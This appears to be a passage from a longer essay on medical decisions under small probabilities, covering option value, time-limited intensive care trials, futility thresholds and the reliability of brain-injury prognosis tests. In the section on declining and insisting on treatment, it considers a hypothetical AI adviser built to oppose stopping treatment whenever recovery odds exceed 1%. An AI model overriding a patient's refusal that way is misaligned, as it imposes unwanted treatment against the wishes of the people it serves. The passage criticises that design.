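A second look at Margaret's biopsy is worth having because she can still choose afterwards. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this benefit of waiting in decisions about developing wild land. A landowner who delays felling an ancient forest can still fell it later, but cannot restore it once it is gone. If waiting is likely to bring useful information, felling now is justified only if its benefits exceed those of preservation by an extra margin. That margin is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

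Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to suicide in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They criticised an economic model in which people end their lives once they expect the rest of life to be worth less than a fixed minimum. They argued that the model left out the value of waiting to see whether things improve. This value can be positive even when a person expects life to get worse, as long as there is some chance of improvement.

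But a positive option value does not show that waiting is worth what it costs. With the earlier values of *V* = 20 and *S* = 1 and a 2% chance of recovery, continuing Joseph's treatment to the end is worth −0.58, compared with 0 for stopping. Now suppose that a short trial of further treatment would reveal for certain whether he was going to recover. If he was, the doctors would continue. If not, they would stop. When the trial costs *c*, measured on the same scale as *S*, its expected value is

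0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0 − *c* = 0.4 − *c*

The trial is therefore better than stopping now if its harm is less than *pV*, which is 0.4. If failed treatment would last ten weeks and its harm built up evenly, the trial could last up to four weeks. If the chance of recovery were one in 10,000, *pV* would be only 0.002, and the trial would have to end within about three and a half hours.

Real trials are less conclusive. Suppose that 80% of patients who would recover show a hopeful sign during the trial, and so do 5% of those who would not. If the doctors continue only when they see the sign, and later failure still counts as the full loss of 1, the trial is worth 0.016 × 20 − 0.049 × 1, or about 0.27, before subtracting the burden of the trial itself. For every 1,000 patients who undergo the trial, the doctors would also stop treating four who would have recovered.

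### When waiting reveals nothing

If a trial cannot change the decision, it has no option value. Suppose Joseph's doctors wait a week without new tests and learn nothing about his chance of recovery. That chance would still be 2%, and stopping would still be better than continuing to the end, so Joseph would have borne the burdens of the week for nothing. A probability-minimising rule would nevertheless require another week, and then another.

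If some patients who recover would have improved by now, a lack of improvement lowers a patient's chance of recovery. Suppose that half of the remaining patients who will recover wake up each week, and that the burden of a week of treatment is 0.08. Joseph's chance of waking in the first week is 1%, so that week is worth 0.01 × 20, or 0.2. If he does not wake, his chance of recovery falls to about 1%, and the second week is worth 0.1. After another week without improvement, his chance is about 0.5%, and a third week is worth only 0.05, which is less than the burden of treatment. The doctors should therefore wait two weeks and then stop, although he still has some chance of recovery.

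Waiting can also take away Margaret's option of assisted dying, because she may lose capacity or become unable to swallow the drug. An adviser that counts only her death as irreversible would miss this loss. Where the law allows her to keep the drug and decide later whether to take it, getting the prescription now would leave both choices open.

Under some absolute prohibitions, getting more information can lead to a worse outcome. Barrington imagines Ronnie pointing a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing will kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. Rounding the 1% risk down to zero can permit Ronnie to fire. But if he looked first, the rule would forbid firing when the first chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to fire when it was empty. Looking could therefore prevent him from saving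 many people. Joseph's trial does not create this conflict, because if it shows that he is recovering, the duty and expected value both favour continuing.

### Time-limited trials in intensive care

Doctors already use this reasoning in time-limited trials. They agree with the patient or surrogate to continue treatment for a set period, then review it against signs of improvement they chose in advance. For Joseph's brother, this would replace an open-ended decision with a date and a list of signs to look for.

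Some evidence suggests that waiting gives doctors useful information. In 2007, Lecuyer and colleagues reported on 188 cancer patients on ventilators who received full intensive care for several days before doctors reconsidered. Among the 103 still alive on the fifth day, nothing measured at admission clearly separated those who later survived from those who died. Organ failure scores predicted survival better on the sixth day than at admission or on the third.

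The right length for a trial of intensive care depends on the illness. In 2016, Shrime and colleagues simulated such trials for cancer patients and found that one to four days might be enough for those with solid tumours and a poor prognosis, while those with blood cancers or less severe illness seemed to benefit from longer trials. These studies measured survival, so they do not show how long it takes to find out whether someone like Joseph will return to a life he would accept.

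Chang and colleagues (2021) trained staff in the intensive care units of three public hospitals in Los Angeles to offer time-limited trials to patients with advanced illness, and compared 113 patients treated before the training with 96 treated afterwards. The share of families who had a formal meeting with staff rose from 60% to 96%. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, and the share of patients on ventilators fell from 86% to 73%. About 58% died in hospital in both periods.

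This suggests that the trials reduced burdensome treatment without causing more deaths, but the study was small and did not assign patients at random. Its results are compatible with the death rate rising or falling by about 13 percentage points. The study could not come close to detecting a difference of one recovery in 100, which could decide whether Joseph's treatment is worthwhile.

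## How small a chance do doctors and patients treat as none?

When a trial of intensive care fails, doctors may conclude that the remaining chance of recovery is too small to justify more treatment. They have long argued about how small it must be, usually in debates about medical futility. A treatment is futile if it has no reasonable prospect of helping the patient. If Joseph's ventilator were futile in this sense, many ethicists would let his doctors remove it even if his brother wanted to keep it.

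### One hundred failures in a row

In 1990 the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and the ethicists Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed a numerical test, which they called quantitative futility. Under it, doctors should regard a treatment as futile if they conclude from their own experience, their colleagues' experience or published data that it has failed in the last 100 cases.

By the rule of three, 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%, which is higher than the proposal's supporters seem to intend. Jecker (2023), in *Medical Futility and Physician Assisted Death*, gives the example of resuscitating patients whose chance of survival is no better than 1 in 100. Doctors would need about 300 consecutive failures to show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1%. Few doctors could recall 300 patients who closely resembled Joseph, so personal experience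 is a poor basis for the test.

In 2008, Sasson and colleagues used data on 5,505 cardiac arrests outside hospital in the United States to test rules for when ambulance crews should stop resuscitation. Of the 2,592 patients who met the simpler rule for stopping, five (about 0.2%) survived to leave hospital. This is convincing evidence that fewer than 1% of such patients survive, but those five people would probably have died if the crews had followed the rule.

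Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen also described qualitative futility, in which a treatment works but the result is too poor to count as a benefit. Jecker's examples include ventilating someone in a permanent vegetative state, who can never appreciate the treatment, and keeping alive a patient who will never leave intensive care or be able to do anything there beyond staying alive. The reasoning depends on the difference between effects and benefits. Early nineteenth-century doctors, for example, had drugs that reliably made patients vomit or sweat without making them better.

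The numerical test also depends on a judgement of this kind, because someone has to decide what success means before counting 100 cases. For example, if success only means moving air into Joseph's lungs, his ventilator has always succeeded.

### Where doctors draw the line

Doctors do not agree on 1% as the cutoff. For *Use of the Medical Futility Rationale in Do-Not-Attempt-Resuscitation Orders* (1995), Curtis, Park and colleagues interviewed 44 junior doctors at two American hospitals about 145 patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation. The doctors said quantitative futility applied to 75 of these patients. They put the chance of surviving resuscitation and leaving hospital at zero for 60% of the 75, and at 5% or more for 32%. Their highest estimate was 75%.

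Nobody could reasonably call a 75% chance futile, and Curtis and colleagues concluded that some of the doctors had misunderstood the concept. They also found that, after adjusting for the doctors' own survival estimates, the odds of a judgement of quantitative futility were 2.7 times as high for nonwhite patients as for white patients, so the judgement apparently reflected something besides the chance of success.

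In *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, Kadooka, Asai and Bito (2012) asked 401 Japanese physicians and 1,134 members of the public to name the chance of success below which they would judge a treatment futile. The physicians' answers ranged from 0% to 80% and the public's from 0% to 95%, with a median of 10% in both groups. About 41% of the physicians and 34% of the public gave no figure, and many respondents commented that the threshold would depend on the case. Success meant achieving the intended physical effect, so the same people might have given different figures for recovery.

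Written definitions of futility vary too, so a treatment with a 4% chance of success can count as futile under one and not another. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a review of published cases, describes a quantitatively futile treatment as one with a 0–2% chance of working. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments*, on patients with severe injuries, gives possible thresholds of a 90% or 95% likelihood of death, which would make treatment futile even with a 10% or 5% chance of survival.

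Some of this variation makes sense. *Medical futility decisions and physicians' legal defensiveness (1996)* reports that most of the 301 physicians surveyed at academic medical centres in Texas thought the threshold should be lower for patients who could benefit more, such as conscious patients, and higher for patients in a persistent vegetative state. The break-even probability also falls as the possible benefit grows. By that formula, a 1% threshold implies that recovery is 99 times as good as failed treatment is bad, while the Japanese median of 10% implies a ratio of nine.

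### Does "futile" hide a value judgement?

In 1992 three American physicians, Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader, argued that doctors should largely stop using the word "futility". A doctor who calls a treatment futile seems to be reporting a medical fact, but is often judging that a small chance, or a short extension of life, is not worth pursuing. A patient with different goals might disagree without being mistaken about the medicine. They also doubted that doctors could estimate very small chances reliably, and thought that doctors who wanted to stop treatment because of cost or professional standards should argue for that openly.

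Some critics of the broader concept would call a treatment futile only if it cannot achieve its physical effect, which a doctor can determine without deciding what makes life worth living. Defenders of the 1990 proposal reply that this definition also contains a value judgement, because it counts keeping an organ working as a success whether or not the patient benefits. They accept that their own threshold is not value-free, but argue that doctors have to set a limit somewhere and that colleagues can scrutinise a stated limit more easily than an unstated one. They add that if resuscitation has a one in 100 chance of success, offering it means putting 99 patients through a painful procedure for nothing.

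The defenders are right that every definition involves value judgements, but this does not mean the medical profession should make them, particularly when its members' thresholds range from 0% to 80%. The argument about the 99 patients is strong if most of them would have refused resuscitation. It is weaker if all 100 understood the odds and asked for it anyway, because each may have thought the chance worth the burden.

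Jecker also supports the 1% threshold by comparing it with the standard of evidence in clinical trials, but the two percentages measure different things. A 1% significance level means that a treatment that does nothing would appear to have an effect in at most 1% of trials. It does not set a minimum success rate. If 50 of 10,000 treated patients survived and none of 10,000 untreated patients did, the trial would provide very strong evidence that the treatment worked, even though it helped only 0.5% of patients.

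In 1996 the AMA's ethics council, CEJA, recommended deciding case by case whether treatment was futile, through a fair process that took account of the people involved. It declined to settle on a definition of futility.

### "Potentially inappropriate" treatment

Five critical-care societies, four American and one European, took a similar approach in a 2015 joint statement. They reserved "futile" for treatments that cannot achieve their intended physical effect. They introduced the term "potentially inappropriate" for treatments that might achieve what the patient or family wants, but that doctors believe they have good ethical reasons not to provide. "Potentially" means that the doctors' view is provisional until someone else has reviewed it.

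The review has seven steps. Doctors bring in expert help to negotiate an agreement, tell the family in writing how the process works, and get a second medical opinion. A hospital committee then considers the case. If the committee agrees with the doctors, they look for another hospital willing to provide the treatment and tell the family about any right to appeal outside the hospital. They may withhold or stop the treatment only after doing all of this. Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units*, a summary of the statement, explains that the process matters so much because there are usually no clear rules about which treatments to provide, and the patients are often incapacitated and have little chance of finding care elsewhere.

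Under the 2015 terms, Joseph's ventilator is not futile at a 1% chance of recovery, or even at zero, because it still breathes for him. It is harder to say whether the ventilator is potentially inappropriate under those terms, because the societies gave examples but no clear definition. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (2016) says intensive care is generally inappropriate when there is no reasonable expectation that the patient will survive outside an acute hospital, or none that the patient's brain will recover enough for the patient to perceive the benefits of treatment. This definition includes no number, so doctors still have to decide whether a 1% chance is a reasonable expectation.

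The change in vocabulary has only partly succeeded. Joynt and Schwarz (2026), in *Admission to intensive care*, report that writers still use "futile" and "potentially inappropriate" in different ways. They note a suggestion that "futile" could also cover treatment whose harms clearly outweigh its benefits, which would bring back the kind of judgement the 2015 statement tried to remove from the word. They also think doctors may still withhold potentially inappropriate treatment against a family's wishes, after proper deliberation and where the law allows it.

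### The procedure in Texas

Since 1999, the Texas Advance Directives Act has let a doctor who considers life-sustaining treatment medically inappropriate refer the dispute to a hospital ethics committee. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must help look for another provider and continue treatment in the meantime. If it finds none by the deadline, the doctor may stop treatment.

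Originally, families could receive as little as 48 hours' notice of the committee meeting, and the hospital had to continue treatment for only 10 days after giving them the written decision. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 increased the notice to seven days and the continued treatment to 25 days. They also restricted the procedure to patients who lack capacity or cannot communicate, so it could apply to Joseph but not to Margaret.

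Suppose Joseph's brother wanted the ventilator to continue and the doctors disagreed. The process would now take at least a month, up from about 12 days. The extra time gives his brother a better chance of finding another hospital, and it may show whether Joseph is improving. A court can extend the deadline, but only if another provider is reasonably likely to accept him. The judge does not have to decide whether the doctors' prognosis is right. The Act sets no probability below which treatment becomes inappropriate.

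### What patients say about a 1% chance

The best-known figure for patients is also 1%. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, proposed a rule that predicts incapacitated Americans would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it if the chance was lower. If the rule is accurate, most people in Joseph's position would want to continue at 2%.

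The evidence for the 1% figure is much narrower than the rule. Shalowitz and colleagues drew on polls in which most Americans judged a permanent coma, or a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, to be no better than death. In one poll, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. These polls asked about conditions with no chance of recovery, not a 1% chance. They cite only a 1990 survey about chemotherapy, conducted at a London hospital, for the claim that many Americans want treatment at 1%.

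In that survey, 100 people with newly diagnosed cancer said what chance of a cure would make a hypothetical course of intensive chemotherapy with severe side effects worthwhile. Their median answer was 1%. The median was 50% among 100 similar people without cancer, and the medians for groups of doctors and nurses ranged from 10% to 50%. About 53% of the patients would have accepted the treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, compared with 19% of the people without cancer.

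The survey is good evidence that many cancer patients will accept chemotherapy for a small chance of a cure, and that healthy people, including their doctors, may not expect them to. It does not show that most people would want life support for a 1% chance of thinking and communicating again. A cure for cancer is usually a much better outcome than that, and someone having chemotherapy can change their mind partway through. The survey also cannot show how many would have accepted a chance of one in 1,000, because the lowest chance respondents could choose was 1%.

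Joseph had no known serious illness until his heart stopped, so a survey taken the week before would have grouped him with the people whose median answer was 50%. If he could answer now, he might say 1%. It isn't clear which answer his doctors should try to predict.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested their rule on hypothetical scenarios from earlier studies. It matched patients' choices in 78.5% of cases, about as often as the patients' surrogates did (78.4%). But many of the scenarios gave no probabilities and described recovery only in words such as "unlikely". For those, the researchers had the rule predict refusal if the description was negative and acceptance if it was positive. A patient told that waking from a coma was unlikely might have imagined a 5% chance, for which the 1% rule would have predicted acceptance rather than refusal. The test therefore supports a looser conclusion that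 people tend to want treatment when the prospects sound good and refuse it when they sound bad.

### Newer surveys

Later surveys have not found a common threshold among patients or the public. In *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment*, Zink, Horvath and Stadlbauer (2021) asked 1,052 people to imagine being in hospital with a life-threatening disease and to mark on a slider the chance of survival they would need before accepting a risky and uncomfortable treatment. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. About 29% of respondents chose a threshold of 33% or less, 37% chose 34% to 66%, and 34% chose a higher one.

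These thresholds look very high if the alternative was certain death, but the question did not specify what would happen without treatment, so some people may have assumed they had a fair chance of surviving anyway. The sample was also unusual, because Zink and colleagues recruited through emails and Facebook, and 73% of the respondents worked in health care. The survey is better evidence that people differ than it is of what a typical patient wants.

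Respondents cared a great deal about the condition in which they would survive. When treatment was certain to save their life but might leave them severely disabled and needing long-term care, 73% would accept no more than a 33% risk of that outcome. Joynt and Schwarz describe a similar division among people aged 80 or over. Many place a high value on staying alive and would want intensive care, but there is also a large body of evidence, mostly from Western countries, that older people consider permanent dependence worse than death, especially if their thinking is impaired.

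Other people may want treatment even when doctors see no chance of success. In the Japanese survey, Kadooka and colleagues described a man with advanced lung cancer who wanted more chemotherapy, although his doctors expected no drug to work. About 65% of the public would have given it to him, compared with 33% of the physicians. Zink and colleagues cite an American study in which 32% of surrogates chose to continue treatment when the patient's chance of survival was below 1%, and 18% did so even when the doctor thought there was no chance. Some of these surrogates may have doubted the forecast, while others may have wanted more time with the patient or thought it their duty to continue.

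These results make it hard for an adviser to justify any single default threshold. Applying a 1% threshold to everyone would impose unwanted treatment on some patients, while a 10% threshold would deny others a chance they would want to take.

### Declining treatment and insisting on it

Futility standards developed for disputes in which someone wants treatment and the doctor does not. A 1993 essay in Health Progress calls this a "great reversal" from the time of Karen Ann Quinlan, the unconscious young woman whose parents went to court in the 1970s to have her ventilator removed. Doctors then often thought they had a duty to treat to the end, and families tried to stop them. An AI adviser that opposes stopping treatment because of a tiny chance of recovery would bring back the earlier kind of dispute, which the futility threshold was not designed to settle.

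A capable patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. Jecker limits patients' choice to treatments that are not futile, and Joynt and Schwarz report that the law in most Western countries does not let patients demand ineffective treatment. The futility threshold therefore matters only when the patient wants to continue treatment.

| Chance of benefit | Patient wants treatment | Patient wants to stop |
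|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Doctors normally provide it | Doctors stop |
| Below the threshold | Doctors may decline | Doctors stop |

The 1990 proposal limits the treatment patients can demand. A developer might turn it into a limit on what they can refuse, by building an adviser that opposes stopping treatment whenever the chance of recovery is above 1%. Some doctors seem to have done the same. In the Texas survey, those who were extremely defensive about legal risk tended to define futility in whatever way gave them the most freedom to oppose patients who wanted less treatment.

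The standards offer an indirect argument against such an adviser. If doctors may withhold a treatment with a 1% chance of success from someone who wants it, it is hard to see why a chance of one in 10,000 should be enough to impose treatment on someone who does not. This will not persuade people who reject the 1% standard, as Truog and others did. Nor will it persuade people who think that doctors decline to treat in order to save resources or avoid inflicting harm, and that these reasons have no bearing on the value of the patient's remaining chance. Both groups could still accept that a capable patient may refuse treatment at any odds.

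Joseph does not fit either column of the table, because nobody knows what he wants. At a 2% chance of recovery, his treatment is not futile by the 1% standard, so if his brother asked the doctors to continue, they would have no ground for refusing. But in deciding whether to ask, his brother still has to judge whether Joseph would have thought a 2% chance worth the treatment.

The table doesn't cover Margaret's request for a lethal drug either, since a right to refuse treatment does not include a right to assistance in dying. Still, *Assisted death in eating disorders* describes American cases in which doctors justified prescribing lethal drugs to people with anorexia partly on the ground that more treatment would be futile. But futility describes the prospects of a particular treatment. Another round of chemotherapy might be futile for Margaret while better pain relief would help her a great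 deal. Jecker defends helping some patients to die after doctors have stopped futile treatment, but only patients who are terminally ill and close to death, have exhausted the options for comfort care, and want to die sooner.

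## How often do patients judged beyond recovery after brain injury recover?

A 1% threshold is only useful if doctors can tell which side of it a patient is on. Joseph's chance depends mainly on how much damage his brain suffered while his heart was not pumping blood. When several recommended tests all indicate severe damage, a good outcome seems to be very rare. But the studies of such patients who stayed on treatment are too small to distinguish a zero chance from a chance of several percent. Many other patients die after doctors stop treatment, so nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

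### Tests after a cardiac arrest

Most people who do well after a cardiac arrest wake within three or four days, so outcomes are hardest to predict for patients who, like Joseph, are still unconscious after that. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts, and to rule out sedatives and other temporary causes of unconsciousness, before drawing conclusions. A poor outcome is then likely if the patient has at least two of six signs.

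The American Heart Association's guideline *Part 11*, published the same year, uses similar tests but starts the waiting period later. It recommends waiting at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature has returned to normal and sedatives have stopped. For patients who were cooled, that usually means at least five days after the arrest, so Joseph may only just have reached that point.

| Sign | What doctors find | False positive rate |
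|---|---|---|
| Absent reflexes | Neither pupil reacts to light and neither eye blinks when touched | 0% to 52% for pupils, lowest from 72 hours |
| Absent nerve signal | Electrical pulses at the wrists produce no response on either side of the brain's surface | 0.2% (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.0%) |
| Severely abnormal EEG | The brain's electrical activity is nearly flat or comes in isolated bursts | 7% in a trial with 845 patients |
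| High NSE, a protein that injured nerve cells release | More than 60 micrograms per litre of blood | 0% (95% confidence interval 0% to 17%) |
| Status myoclonus | Continuous jerking of the body within 72 hours | 0% to 6% |
| Severe damage on a scan | Widespread brain swelling on CT, or extensive injury on MRI | 0% to 3% for CT in one trial, 0% to 44% for MRI |

The figures for pupils, jerking and MRI come from the American Heart Association, and the others from Nolan and colleagues. Where the table gives a range without a confidence interval, the range shows how much results varied between studies or testing times.

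The NSE result shows why the intervals matter. A study of 660 patients found no false positives, but the true false-positive rate could be as high as 17%. Only patients who do well can be false positives, and testing about 20 of them would produce an interval that wide.

Some signs that doctors once relied on have proved very unreliable. The American Heart Association reports false positive rates of up to 75% for one such sign, in which a patient responds to pain by only stiffly extending the arms or by not moving them at all. In a trial of 821 comatose patients, an EEG that did not change when staff touched or spoke to the patient had a false positive rate of 40% (95% confidence interval 34% to 45%).

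Joseph may also define a "poor outcome" differently from these studies. Most count an outcome as good only if the patient can live independently, though some count any return to consciousness. A prediction of a poor outcome can therefore count as correct even if the patient wakes and recognises relatives but needs daily care. For a patient who would accept that life, the published rates understate how often the tests are wrong.

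### From a false positive rate to a patient's chance

Suppose that 1,000 patients are unconscious three days after a cardiac arrest and that 300 of them would recover if treatment continued. A test wrongly labels as hopeless 1% of those who would recover (its false positive rate) and correctly labels 40% of those who would not (its sensitivity). It therefore labels 3 of the 300 and 280 of the other 700 as hopeless. Of these 283 patients, 3 would recover, or about 1.1%.

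The patient's chance is close to the false positive rate here only because 300 and 280 are close. If 600 of the 1,000 would recover, the same test would label 166 patients hopeless, and 6 of them, or 3.6%, would recover. If only 100 would recover, the test would label 361 patients hopeless, and 1 of them, or about 0.3%, would recover. An adviser needs to know how good Joseph's prospects were before the test. His prospects would be better if paramedics restarted his heart after five minutes than after 40.

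A patient without the bad sign may still not recover. In the original example, 717 patients lack the sign, but only 297 of them, or about 41%, would recover.

Requiring a second bad result can greatly reduce the risk of error if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both tests will give bad results for 112 of the 700 patients who would not recover and, on average, for 0.03 of the 300 who would. The chance of recovery after two bad results is then about one in 3,700.

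But if lingering sedatives caused the first test's errors and also make the second test wrong in half of those cases, an average of 1.5 patients who would recover will have two bad results. If 112 patients who would not recover also have two bad results, the chance of recovery after both tests is about 1.3%, no lower than after one.

Different things can distort different kinds of test, which is a reason to combine them. Sedatives can suppress reflexes and alter an EEG, but the nerve signal persists under the common sedatives propofol and midazolam. Sedatives do not affect NSE levels, but broken red blood cells in the sample can raise them. Nolan and colleagues recommend treating a normal or slightly raised NSE level as a warning that the other tests may be wrong. If results conflict, the American Heart Association advises that doctors can keep observing the patient and repeat the tests.

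### What error rate would doctors accept?

In *Prognostication after cardiac arrest*, Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues (2019) asked 640 medical professionals, most of them senior doctors, what false positive rate they would accept for withdrawing life support from patients who might otherwise have recovered. Of these, 56% chose 0.1% or less. Palliative care staff accepted higher rates than others, and respondents with less than five years' experience wanted lower rates than those with more than ten.

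Guidelines have had to use a weaker standard. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* calls a sign "reliable" if its estimated false positive rate is at most 3% and, in most studies, the upper confidence limit is at most 10%. By the rule of three, showing that a sign's false positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients who recovered, none of whom had the sign. No single hospital could collect that many in a reasonable time.

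For the opposite error, 59% of respondents would accept continuing treatment in no more than 1% of patients whose injuries were irrecoverable. In the example, that is 7 patients out of 700, but the test fails to identify 420. Existing tests cannot come close to meeting both demands. If doctors wait for a near-certain sign before withdrawing treatment, they will continue treating many people who never recover.

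### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The published false positive rates may also be too low. Suppose that the test in the example is worse than anyone realises, and gives a bad result for 30 of the 300 patients who would recover. Doctors trust the test and withdraw life support from everyone with a bad result, so all 30 die. A researcher later finds that no patient with a bad result survived, and reports a false positive rate of 0% when the true rate is 10%.

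When doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient to die, their prediction can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The death then looks like evidence that they were right to stop, which can mislead both doctors and researchers. Prediction models trained on these patients' records can learn the same mistake.

Gloomy forecasts have many opportunities to affect outcomes. According to the American Heart Association, most deaths from brain injury after cardiac arrest follow withdrawal of life support because of a poor prognosis. *Burying our mistakes* reports that up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. A gloomy forecast can also affect the outcome when treatment continues, because patients whom doctors expect to do badly may not get surgery or monitoring of the pressure in their skull.

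Doctors often decide early to withdraw life support. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. When doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the arrest and a quarter within 37 hours. Some withdrawals therefore came before the recommended tests could give a reliable answer. Among patients who woke and survived to leave hospital, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake.

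### What happens when treatment continues

The best check on the tests is to use them where doctors rarely withdraw life support, as in South Korea. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022) applied an earlier version of the European two-sign rule to two groups of patients there in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*. They found no false positives in either group, and the rule identified 58% of the patients who did badly in one group and 60% in the other. An Italian study in which doctors did not withdraw treatment also found no false positives for any recommended pair of signs.

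These results suggest that early withdrawal alone does not explain the low error rates. But they do not remove the problem completely. As Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who think a patient is beyond help may treat that patient less intensively even where they would not switch off a ventilator.

In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest, leaving out anyone whose life support was withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the remaining 101 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability or better, and eight of those 33 had no symptoms. Being unconscious on the third day therefore doesn't by itself show that a patient is beyond recovery.

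Single tests made more mistakes in the first week than in the second.

| Bad sign | Good outcomes despite the sign, first week | Good outcomes despite the sign, by day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Severely abnormal EEG | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 |
| Absent nerve signal | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| High NSE | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

The denominators are the patients with good outcomes who had each test, and the figures for day 14 use each patient's latest result.

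Fifteen patients had at least two bad signs in the first week, and one of them did well. That patient had absent reflexes and a severely abnormal EEG, the two signs that sedatives can most easily cause, but a normal nerve signal and an NSE level below the cut-off. By the second week, all the bad signs had gone. A doctor who relied only on the number of bad signs in the first week would have judged the patient likely to do badly.

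None of the 16 patients who had two or more bad signs by day 14 did well. This supports the tests, but with so few patients, the chance of a good outcome could still be as high as about 17% at 95% confidence. It is probably much lower, given the Korean and Italian results. The German study also left out 39 patients whose treatment stopped early. Their test results were generally worse than those of the patients who did badly under continued treatment. Nearly half of their available nerve tests showed no signal, compared with 7% in the other group. Most of the 39 probably had very poor prospects, although nobody can know how many would have recovered.

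Waiting makes an EEG less able to identify patients who will have poor outcomes. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that a severely abnormal EEG identifies about 50% of these patients at 12 hours, but only about 10% after the seventh day, because the EEG pattern often improves even in patients who do not. A later EEG is therefore less likely to wrongly predict a poor outcome for someone who would recover, but more likely to leave the family without an answer.

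Simple observation can help at that stage. Goetze and colleagues also scored patients' responses to sound, touch and commands on a 23-point scale. A patient's initial score poorly predicted the outcome, but the best score in the first two weeks improved the forecasts. Ten patients had no bad signs in the first week but a best score of 3 or less, and nine of them did badly. For Joseph, this would support a time-limited trial with repeated examinations, if he would have accepted the extra treatment.

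### Could patients who died have recovered?

Elmer and colleagues also tried to estimate what would have happened to the patients who died. Of the 2,391 patients in the study, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The study included patients who died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest because doctors might have held back treatments that could have saved them. Three or four of 38 specialists reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

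In 64% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, but the typical estimate was below 1%. All the specialists put it at 1% or more in only 16% of cases, at 5% or more in about 5%, and at 10% or more in about 1%. These figures are specialists' estimates, not rates of actual recovery.

The specialists agreed that 227 patients had at least a 1% chance of recovery. About two of them would have left hospital awake if each had a 1% chance, and about 11 if each had a 5% chance. These are serious losses, but a small share of the 1,431 deaths. Some of the survivors would have depended on others for daily care, but the study counted this as a good outcome because patients often improve after leaving hospital.

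The specialists may have been too pessimistic, because they knew the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where early withdrawal of life support is common. They correctly gave high estimates for 30 survivors whose records the researchers had mixed in, but those records ran up to hospital discharge, which made recovery easier to predict than in the first few days. The specialists also disagreed with each other, and in 48% of cases they were split over whether the chance of recovery was above or below 1%. If experts with full records cannot agree on whether a patient's chance is above 1%, a hospital cannot apply that threshold precisely, and an adviser should not present one expert's estimate as settled.

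Elmer and colleagues do not conclude that the withdrawals were wrong. A family may reasonably decide to stop treatment even when recovery is possible, because of the patient's likely quality of life or the burden of further intensive care.

The uncertainty seems greater after traumatic brain injury than after cardiac arrest. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a study of moderate and severe traumatic brain injury at two Dutch hospitals, found that about 71% of deaths in hospital followed withdrawal of life support. Researchers therefore need a way to estimate how those patients would have fared if life support had continued.

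Sanders and colleagues attempted this in 2024 with data from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury. They matched patients who died after treatment was withdrawn with patients whose treatment continued but who had been about equally likely to have it withdrawn, judging by age, injuries and other characteristics. Of 56 matched patients whose treatment continued and who were followed for six months, 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, regained at least partial independence, meaning they could be left alone at home for eight hours a day. Among the patients most likely to have had treatment withdrawn, some had recovered this far at 12 months, but none had at six.

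One in seven is far above the futility thresholds that doctors usually propose. It may be an overestimate, because matching only accounts for what researchers recorded. Doctors or families may have stopped treatment because of a detail on a scan or years of frailty, which the matched patients may not have shared. Still, *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* cites the result as a sign that clinicians may underestimate the chance of recovery, and recommends that intensive care teams follow up on how their patients did. Joseph's brain injury came from a lack of oxygen, so his brother should not apply the one-in-seven figure to him.

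### From a "permanent" vegetative state to a "chronic" one

Some patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this a vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. In 1994 an American task force proposed calling it permanent after 12 months if a physical blow caused it, and after three months if the cause was something else, such as a cardiac arrest.

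Studies have found that some patients regain consciousness after the point at which doctors would have called their condition permanent. In an Italian study of 50 patients published in 2010, about a fifth became responsive after that point. In 2018 the American Academy of Neurology and two partner organisations recommended replacing "permanent" with "chronic" and stating how long the condition had lasted, because "permanent" implied that recovery was impossible, which the evidence did not support. They also advised doctors not to tell families in the first 28 days that the prognosis is uniformly poor.

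The patients who recovered late usually remained severely disabled. Some could communicate reliably or do part of their own daily care, but most depended on others. The change of name therefore matters less to someone who would accept only an independent life.

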